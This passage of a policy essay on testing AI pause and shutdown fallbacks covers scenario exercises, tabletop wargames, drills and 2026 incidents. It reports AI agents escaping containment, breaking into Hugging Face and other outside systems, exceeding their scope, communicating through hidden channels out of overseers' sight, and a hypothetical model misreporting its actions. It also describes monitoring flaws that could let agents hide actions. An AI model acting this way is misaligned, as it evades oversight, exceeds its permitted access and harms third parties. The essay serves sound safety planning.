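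Mylius reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA to a service's reliability, part-time over five months. If Google had done the analysis at the start, fixing the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is a hindsight judgement about ordinary service failures. Mylius suggests using STPA to complement or check existing methods, including emergency procedures. STPA doesn't provide probabilities, so the developer would still have to decide which resulting scenarios deserve a full test.

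### Writing the story of a policy

Nobody can calculate a capital ratio for an international halt, but its supporters can write out, step by step, what would happen. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls this "scenario scrutiny". The writer tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for places where the story runs into difficulty.

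The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A story in which countries sign an agreement and never try to escape it would usually fail this check, because they were racing each other before they signed.

When the AI Futures Project wrote a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause, it noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. It revised an earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop this technology. As a result, the group also changed which policies it wanted governments to adopt now.

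Another of its examples concerns laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. A fictional American company is using a powerful model that it isn't sure it can trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the model if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give up the company's lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to resolve this dilemma. The AI Futures Project accepts that such laws could help in other situations, for example by discouraging a risky release earlier on.

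In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much longer story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

One objection is that a story in which a plan succeeds doesn't test the plan, since the writer can choose events that help it. The AI Futures Project concedes in its essay on scenario scrutiny that a plausible success story isn't enough to show that a policy is good. It treats such a story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint and structural calculations that a builder submits with a bid. The client may still reject the bid, but can rule out builders who have no workable design. The group also warns that writing a detailed story can make its author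 too confident in it, and recommends outside reviewers and several different scenarios.

This is a reasonable defence of using scenario scrutiny to reject bad plans, but a fallback needs a harder test. The success story shows that the halt works on at least one path. Estimating how often it would work requires changing the story at its weakest points and following what happens. The AI Futures Project recommends "what if?" questions for this purpose, such as what would happen if making AI safe proved much harder than expected.

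A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* suggested one such change. Researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres would then no longer be enough. Another commenter replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms. The first was not satisfied, because the plan doesn't punish researchers for sharing new discoveries. Anyone testing the halt could use a scenario in which such a method appears online two years after the agreement begins. The pass mark would be a time limit for members to find and stop anyone who uses it.

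The equilibrium check can make a story unrealistic. One reader of the essay on scenario scrutiny objected that national leaders sometimes act out of ego or on a whim, and that a public insult could change a country's AI policy without changing its interests. A writer who controls every character may struggle to invent behaviour that seems irrational but believable. The AI Futures Project also runs role-playing exercises in which each participant pursues one actor's goals, so participants can do things that no single author planned.

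## Scenario exercises with the people who would decide

Anyone who writes a scenario or calculates the chance that a pause would work has to guess what executives would do. Organizers of a *tabletop exercise* can instead watch the people who would make the decision, or people with similar experience, respond to an invented emergency as it develops. In the earlier three-link example, the decision to pause caused more failures than either the trigger or the pause itself, and documents contain little information about it. Under the developer's policy, the head of safety can order a pause alone. In an exercise, she might call the chief executive first, and he might ask the lawyers, who might want to see test results that nobody has brought.

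An exercise can show whether people recognise the trigger when it arrives among other news, agree on who has authority, and use the fallback when they have reasons not to. It provides much less evidence about what happens after they give the order. Players can announce that engineers have stopped the model, but only a technical drill can show that the engineers are able to. The organisers also decide whether stopping the model has the intended effect in the exercise.

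### Robot Insurgency

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise about a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, each with a different group. RAND designed the exercise to take two hours, with 10 to 16 participants and no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

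In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to autonomous AI agents, which have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

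The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would ideally join |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation |

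The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while seeking its close cooperation against a rogue AI. This is a serious form of wrong-way risk for any international fallback. An attack by an AI may at first look like an attack by the country whose help is most needed, and a military response based on the wrong guess could make that help impossible to get. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which makes this risk worse.

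Players in every run asked for faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The AI developer could similarly begin its own pause with steps that are useful whether its model has escaped, a hacker has stolen it or a customer is misusing it.

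All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but thought the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether anyone could switch off only the dangerous ones, or how to coordinate with the many companies, some abroad, that make and run them. Some players suggested building physical switches into devices, in case a compromised system ignored an electronic command. One group noted that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks that officials would use to organise their response.

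In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, the option whose assumptions Vermeer found uncertain. Two groups also discussed the public's role. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous devices themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

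The players wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States hadn't done the thinking or built the capabilities needed to write or carry out such a plan. The exercise therefore showed that people in these roles would look for a fallback and believe they had none, but it didn't test one. Many players also thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the designers had already spread the agents around the world by then, so the players' view is weak evidence about the chances of stopping them earlier.

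### A fallback that disappears between turns

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet.

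In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, an imaginary advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer has public funding and the government's backing. Officials have some leverage because they can press the one company that controls the model to restrict access. In the second turn, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. It is *open-weight*, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so no company can withdraw it.

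Suppose restricting FlowGPT would prevent 80% of the attacks while criminals have no good substitute. Once the competitor is available, nine in ten attackers who lose access might switch to it. The same restriction would then prevent only 8% of the attacks, even if the government carried it out perfectly.

Officials in three countries lost a fallback in the middle of a simulated crisis. The designers scripted the loss, so the exercises provide no evidence of how likely it is. Before the loss, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because they had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. In a real emergency, that debate could last until restricting the model would no longer work.

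The officials also had a reason to delay. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the consequences of turning on a company the state had promoted. The state's backing was therefore a common cause, because it both tied the government to the problem and made it reluctant to use the solution. The officials could not check how dangerous FlowGPT was without relying on the developer's own assessment, which might be biased. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

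The exercises also offer some support for right-way risk. The officials saw that a crisis brings attention, money and political will, and discussed using these to make lasting preparations. But those preparations would mostly help in the next crisis, and would do little for a government that needed to restrict a model this week.

### From general crises to a particular plan

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in a larger RAND programme. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours. The players' beliefs about the technology strongly affected what they wanted to do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a scenario called Two Moonshots in another *Infinite Potential* report. In it, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year, and an American company then claims to have built AGI. Across six runs,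 players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action that bypassed normal government procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of that advantage for an understanding with China. Whether a government is willing to activate an international halt could therefore depend on which of these views its leaders held when the crisis began.

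In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus that someone designed with AI is accidentally released. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants had to consider whether it was better to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. A fallback that only restricts models would have little support from officials who preferred the second approach.

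AI companies have taken part in such exercises for at least two years. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms had just held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants thought such an attack would require a different response playbook than an ordinary hack.

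*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026, executives at several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were privately preparing for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that politicians would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle to, partly because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and because anyone can already download many capable models. An exercise about a government attempt to shut down AI could usefully include these conditions. But an exercise on the politics after a catastrophe can't show whether a company would have paused in time to prevent it.

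Most of these exercises collect measures that players wish they had. Testing a particular fallback requires an exercise built around it. The European Union's Cyber Europe 2026 came closer to this. In June, it simulated attacks on ports and railways and tested the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for the first time, with more than 5,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. The reserve is a pool of private companies that governments can call on during a large attack. Because it has a name, a purpose and a procedure for requesting help, organisers can check whether people remember it and request it correctly.

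### Building an exercise around a pause

Before the players arrive, the AI developer can give them the written pause policy and a pass mark. To pass, the head of safety must order the pause within 24 hours of the trigger and keep it in force until an outside evaluator is satisfied. The players should include the real head of safety, the chief executive, the heads of engineering and sales, a lawyer, and someone from the cloud company that runs the model.

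The first turn leaves the plan intact. Each later turn removes one condition the pause depends on, taken from the developer's existing dependency table.

| Turn | What the players learn | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The newest model went beyond its scope in 20 of 500 tasks, or 4% | None |
| 2 | The next tests give a rate of 1%, but engineers find that the model has been misreporting its actions | Tests reveal the problem |
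| 3 | Two of the largest customers say their software fails on the previous model | Customers can manage without the new model |
| 4 | A rival will release a comparable model in three weeks, and a major investor wants training to resume | Investors tolerate the delay |

Removing one condition at a time makes it easier to see what changed the decision. But the removals accumulate, so a group that gives up in turn 4 may be reacting to everything that has happened since turn 1. If there are several groups, the organisers can vary the order between them.

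Organisers can choose the conditions by asking which ones the response can't do without. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues did this for governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They combined three two-way distinctions, such as whether the harm is intended, to produce eight scenarios for each type of threat. They then rated whether government capabilities would be necessary in each scenario and usable in time. In some scenarios involving a loss of control over AI, they rated as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities as necessary, with no substitute. They judged that most capabilities couldn't be used in time without preparation.

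In this small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues had their own research team rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they warn against putting much weight on the results. But if responses to a loss of control really have so many essential parts, removing almost any of them will defeat the plan, so the developer will learn more by removing the parts that a failure of its safety training is most likely to damage.

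Every turn should end with a decision. In Robot Insurgency, the players recommended actions to an absent president, so none of them had to give an order. In the developer's exercise, the head of safety should sign either a refusal to pause or a pause order worded as the engineers would receive it. Writing the order can expose disagreements that don't come up in discussion.

Timing each step is hard because the group may have only 30 minutes to represent a day. The organisers can instead add up how long the players' requests would take in reality. If a group decides in 20 minutes but insists on repeating tests that take five days, its time counts as five days and it has missed the 24-hour mark. The record should show which request caused the delay and who made it.

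The organisers should also record who refused to pause and why. A head of safety who refuses because she doubts the test results needs better evidence. If she thinks only the chief executive can decide, the policy or her understanding of it needs to change. She may also refuse because she expects the pause to fail, and she could be right. These refusals would look the same in a vote count. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, consider the discussion after a wargame essential because it lets players explain why they made decisions that observers could otherwise only count.

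### Fresh groups and control scenarios

Players who know that an exercise is about pausing may pause to please the organisers, or because they assume that every exercise contains a disaster. A control scenario helps detect this. One kind presents the same failure but leaves all the conditions intact. If groups pause less often in the main version, that is evidence that the missing conditions made a difference. Another presents a false alarm, such as a fault in the testing software. A group that pauses just as readily in that scenario has not shown that it can recognise the trigger.

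A wargame about a US-China crisis shows how to build such comparisons into an exercise. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with national security backgrounds formed 48 teams, and each team received a randomly chosen version of the scenario. The versions differed in the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon, the crew's training, and China's attitude after the weapon had killed Chinese sailors by mistake. China's attitude affected the teams' decisions, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Someone writing a scenario by intuition might easily have expected all three to matter.

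Few developers could find 48 suitable teams. Suppose one finds 16 and randomly gives eight of them the control version. Six of those eight keep the pause in force, compared with two of the eight whose customers can't use the previous model. If customers' problems had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

The small number of suitable players also limits how often the exercise can be repeated. The developer has only one head of safety, who will know the scenario after playing it once. Later groups can include deputies, board members and former executives of other companies, but they are imperfect substitutes. The deputies' own decisions still matter, because an emergency may begin while the head of safety is away.

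### What the results can support

Panda and Reddie describe wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure when there is little real data. They think wargames may be more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences within the game. But they argue that when organisers run a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reached their decisions. Four runs can show that executives disagree about who may order a pause, but not how often that disagreement would prevent one.

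The players in a group influence each other, so a group of 12 provides only one independent decision. The sample size for estimating a probability is therefore the number of groups. Even if groups ordered a pause only 47% of the time, all four groups in an exercise would do so about one time in twenty. At a rate of 74%, ten out of ten groups would do so about as often. Exercises are thus better at finding weaknesses in a plan than at showing that it is reliable.

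Robot Insurgency illustrates how the choice of players matters. Of its 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one current or former official, while another had only current or former officials. RAND chose the officials partly because their offices dealt with AI or they had shown an interest in it. Real presidential advisers might know less about AI and take longer to consider that an AI could be responsible.

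The designers can also determine the result without meaning to. Smith and colleagues say that they chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI, and they made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs. That is reasonable for exploring a new problem, but it makes the four runs harder to compare. Before testing its pause, a developer should have the organisers write down which decisions would allow the players to succeed. If there are none, the exercise can only confirm what the designers already believed, and if almost any decision would succeed, the players' success is little evidence that the plan works.

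The hardest problem is probably that decisions in an exercise have no real consequences. Executives can order a simulated pause without losing a customer or explaining themselves to investors. Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that wargames overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons, and an exercise may similarly overstate executives' willingness to stop their most valuable product. The organisers could make the consequences more vivid by having players write the announcement to customers and read it to the head of sales, but the players' bonuses still wouldn't depend on the result.

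A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. Players lose nothing by ordering a pause in an exercise, so even a weak plan can often pass. Suppose a sound pause plan would pass 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought the plan had a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 60% after a pass, but lower it to 20% after a failure. A failure is weaker evidence if the exercise is unrealistically harsh. If the exercise removes every useful condition at once, a group's refusal to pause doesn't show that the plan would fail in a more typical emergency.

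### Whether language models can stand in for the players

Using a language model to simulate the players would solve the problem of small samples, because a developer could run an exercise hundreds of times overnight. The results would be useful only if the model behaved as the real executives would.

Lamparth and colleagues compared their human teams with older OpenAI models that simulated whole teams' discussions. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, while the newer GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated players discussed their options in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Models like these could not have helped a developer predict whether its own chief executive would overrule its own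 head of safety.

More recent models have not clearly solved this. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and options as groups of American MBA students in four crisis simulations. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

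Each decision in those simulations had three to six options, so a random choice would have matched the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models had little or no advantage over guessing. The wildfire scenario, which had the highest agreement, had only one round, and this may explain part of the fall. The students were not experienced decision-makers, and disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a mistake. But a fallback exercise depends on what people do as conditions get worse, and that is when these models resembled the students least.

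Panda and Reddie object to using models as substitutes at all, because games between models provide data about models and not about the people who would make decisions in a war. They discuss an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three advanced models played leaders in nuclear crises and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They think one likely reason is that published writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. A model playing an AI executive could have a similar bias if companies publish their safety commitments but not the arguments in which they decide not to slow down.

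The objection has less force when a model plays an opponent whose decisions need to be believable more than exact. George Mason University's National Security Institute had an AI play Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries, in an exercise described in its *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The attachés, and experts on Russia who had not taken part, judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible. Their approval would show that the behaviour resembled what experts expect of Russia, which may differ from what Russia would do.

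The objection doesn't apply when a model plays an AI system. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to understand a rogue agent's motives, and a person playing the agent would have to invent them. A model in that role would at least give evidence of how one such system behaves. As with the pre-mortem, the developer shouldn't use the model it may need to contain.

Panda and Reddie also see large benefits in using models to help with games that have human players. Models can draft the news that arrives between turns, prepare answers to likely questions, check the scenario for contradictions and search transcripts for moments when players' reasons didn't match their decisions. This would make it cheaper to run the exercise with more human groups, which would improve its reliability more than adding simulated groups would.

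### Crimson Contagion

An exercise can identify the right problems without improving the fallback. Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, 12 states, hospitals and private companies. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought a new influenza virus to the United States, where it infected 110 million people and killed 586,000.

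The New York Times obtained the department's draft report on the exercise and described it in March 2020. In the exercise, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment, medicines or ventilators. By the time the article appeared, Covid-19 had caused many of the same problems.

The last exercise took place about five months before the first American case of Covid-19. That was too little time to build factories, but it might have been enough to settle which agency would lead and how states should ask for supplies. After its own exercise, the AI developer should separate the quick repairs from the slow ones, give each a named owner and a deadline, and repeat the turn that caused the trouble with people who have not seen it before.

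## Drills and real activations as evidence

A scenario exercise ends when the order to pause is given. In a *drill*, engineers carry out the order by stopping a real training run and moving real customers to the previous model, and they time how long this takes. They may discover that the order goes to a mailing list nobody reads, or that the only person with the right password has left the company.

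### GitLab's missing backups

In January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, thought it had several ways to recover its main database. It kept a second copy that updated continuously and had set up daily full backups, and its cloud provider offered disk snapshots. On 31 January, heavy traffic, partly from spammers, made the second copy fall too far behind to catch up. An engineer working late meant to erase that copy and rebuild it, but ran the command on the main database. About 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained when the engineer stopped it.

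GitLab reported in its public postmortem that its daily backups did not exist. The backup program was older than the database software, so it stopped with an error every time. It sent emails about these errors, but the mail system rejected them because they lacked a valid signature. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers. GitLab recovered only because an engineer happened to copy the database about six hours earlier for other work. Copying the data back took around 18 hours. Customers lost any changes they had made since the copy, which affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

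The daily backups would have failed on any day, so one attempt to restore a backup in a quiet week would have exposed the problem. The second copy probably would have passed the same test, because it worked on most days. It broke because of the traffic that led the engineer to attempt the repair. That traffic was a common cause of the fallback's failure and the mistake that made the fallback necessary.

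### Google's disaster tests

Google has deliberately caused failures in its own systems since 2006, in a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, describes some of the results in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). In one early drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call at the right time. More than 100 people joined in the next drill, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

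Another drill simulated a long power cut at a data centre whose staff could not reach the usual approvers at headquarters. The generators needed a large amount of fuel. Google had a written process for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure cost on his own credit card.

A review of Google's documents would have found a communications plan and a spending process, but the drills showed that people couldn't use them. The drills also showed why one drill isn't enough, since nobody could discover the 40-caller limit until more than 40 people knew about the call.

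Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix anything that goes wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but it means these failures happen when the company is best prepared.

### Making a drill more like an emergency

Suppose the AI developer drills its shutdown 20 times in quiet weeks, with a model that behaves normally, and it works every time. If the shutdown worked less than 86% of the time in such weeks, 20 successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening. But the 20 successes would be equally likely whether the shutdown works in 90% of emergencies or in 10% of them. The drills measure something close to average feasibility across all futures, because most futures are also quiet.

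A drill tests conditional feasibility only if it recreates the conditions that the primary plan's failure would bring. The developer can start the drill at an hour that only the organisers know. It can also pick one person named in the plan at random and tell them not to answer their phone.

A drill's result can depend on customer load because the previous model may run on fewer machines. Suppose those machines can handle 60% of the traffic in the busiest hour, and traffic at night is half the peak. Moving every customer to the previous model would succeed at night, but in the busiest hour 40% of requests would go unanswered. The developer could test peak load without cutting off so many people by sending a tenth of its peak traffic to a tenth of those machines.

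Staff should also practise without their normal tools, because engineers who expect to coordinate a shutdown through internal chat and dashboards may find that the model can read or alter both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters in July 2026.

The developer's policy gives engineers 12 hours to complete the shutdown. A series of drills might produce these invented times.

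| Conditions | Hours to complete the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Announced in advance, quiet week | 3 |
| No notice | 5 |
| No notice, lead engineer absent | 7 |
| No notice, normal tools unavailable | 8 |
| No notice, lead engineer absent and normal tools unavailable | 16 |

Losing the lead engineer adds two hours and losing the tools adds three. A team that loses both needs 16 hours, rather than the 10 it might expect, because only the lead engineer knows how to stop the run by hand. The developer would miss the extra six hours if it tested each loss separately.

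### Plants and hospitals without their AI

When a provider withdraws a model, its customers may need a fallback of their own. In 2022, Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Chemical plants normally have separate safety equipment that shuts down a unit if its pressure or temperature passes a limit, whether or not the AI works. Keeping the unit running by hand is harder than shutting it down, especially for operators who have rarely done it. A hospital has fewer options because stopping work wouldn't make its patients safe.

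People can lose skills they leave to a machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall. Still, a hospital could overestimate its fallback if it assumes its doctors are as good without AI as they were before they started using it.

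A plant or hospital can test the claim that humans can take over by setting a pass mark, such as running for 72 hours without AI within agreed limits on errors and delays. Before the drill, it should decide which signs justify switching the AI off and who may do so without asking permission. Staff then time how long they take to regain safe control. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes, the most experienced shift takes 20, and a night shift that trained with the AI takes 70. Whether the fallback works then depends on who is on duty. After the drill, the site can bring the AI back in an advisory role, so that operators keep practising and can check whether its suggestions are still sound.

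A drill at one hospital can also make the fallback look better than it is. During the drill, the hospital can call in extra staff or send patients to its neighbours, but if a provider withdraws the same model everywhere, the neighbours will be short of help too. To test for that, several hospitals would have to switch off their AI together, at least on paper-based tasks where a delay would do no harm.

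### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Drills cannot recreate a rival's lead or a frightened investor, so the best evidence about those conditions comes from real activations. The two leading American developers had several such activations in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research tasks that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restored a restricted version of this work fairly quickly, then checked each remaining task separately. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).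 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued.

Anthropic discovered in late July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused some of those tests and its riskier training environments.

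On 20 September, another OpenAI model got past its internet restrictions, and OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic began delaying its next model in November, but the delay does not cover smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

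| What happened | When the company noticed | What it stopped | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic found many faulty training environments | Spring | Changes to the environments used in its main training | About a month, from April | Testing and repair of the environments |
| An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June | Authorities heard in September, according to TechSpot | No separate stop reported | – | – |
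| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Early signs in late May, security alert on 19 July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| Anthropic's models entered outside systems, from April onwards | Review began on 23 July | Some security tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, longer for some | Lower-risk training |
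| OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack abilities | 6 August | Astra work that did not meet new security rules, and parts of its release | Several weeks | Astra work that met the rules |
| An OpenAI model got past its internet restrictions | 20 September, within 15 minutes | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of whether AI agents could escape |
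| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope in tests | By late September | Its October release | Permanently, with a successor on 17 November | Other releases |
| Anthropic raised its safety standard, with no incident | – | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Smaller-scale research |

None of these stops took a model away from paying customers. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The hypothetical developer's policy requires it to move customers to an older model for up to 90 days, and nothing in the table shows that a company could do that.

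### How long each company took to notice

A pause can contain a model only if it starts before the model does damage. On 12 May, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other through an unauthorised channel. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

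On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused. According to OpenAI, the response's leaders did not know about the message channel or understand its importance. They repaired the affected service and restarted the security tests, and by 8 July the agents had restored their channel and their internet access. Staff had activated this small fallback quickly, but it didn't last because they had misunderstood the problem.

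The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems a few days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI then stopped tests while agents were still active in its network, which may have limited the harm there but came too late to protect Hugging Face.

Anthropic took longer to notice its own first incident. It happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to the company. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, so a pause that depended on those checks would not have started.

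Outsiders may have to wait even longer. If Australian regulators had been able to order a shutdown over the Medicare incident, they would have had no reason to do so until September, about three months after the event. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but nobody could have known that in advance.

Detection was much faster in September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under a rule OpenAI described in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert was in that category, the run went on for about two hours too long.

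A drill might have found the fault in the automatic shutdown while interrupting only one run. OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room, as described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A model's software needs permission from Control Room before it produces output, and the model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to withdraw that permission. If Control Room fails or comes under attack, requests from OpenAI's most advanced research models stay blocked until it recovers.

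That design removes one source of wrong-way risk, because a model that disabled the stop system would also stop itself. But a person or a monitoring model still has to notice the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A good drill would therefore include a model that tries to avoid the monitor and a deliberate failure of Control Room.

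### Using a pause to test the repairs

OpenAI ran something close to such a drill before it ended the September pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This was a more realistic test than stopping a model that behaves normally, because the agents were trying to escape.

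OpenAI explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it used its strongest models for this work. So the repairs that ended the pause relied partly on the kind of models whose behaviour had made it necessary. A developer that no longer trusted its strongest models enough to run them would need another way to find the flaws, and its repairs might take longer.

Anthropic now recommends a smaller version of this drill to outside organisations that test its models. It suggests that, before an evaluation, they ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so one failed escape attempt gives little reassurance. If a model escaped in one run in 1,000, a single rehearsal would almost certainly end without an escape, but 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one.

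The earlier pause, in August, was less successful at fixing the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next escape came 23 days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. Both pauses stopped work as intended, which shows that OpenAI could carry out a pause, but not that pausing made later training safe.

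### Longer pauses, closer races and disputed evidence

The table shows that leading companies can stop some of their work for 11 days to several weeks, but not how long they could sustain a pause. OpenAI ended its pauses when it judged that its repairs were good enough, so neither lasted until outside pressure forced it to end.

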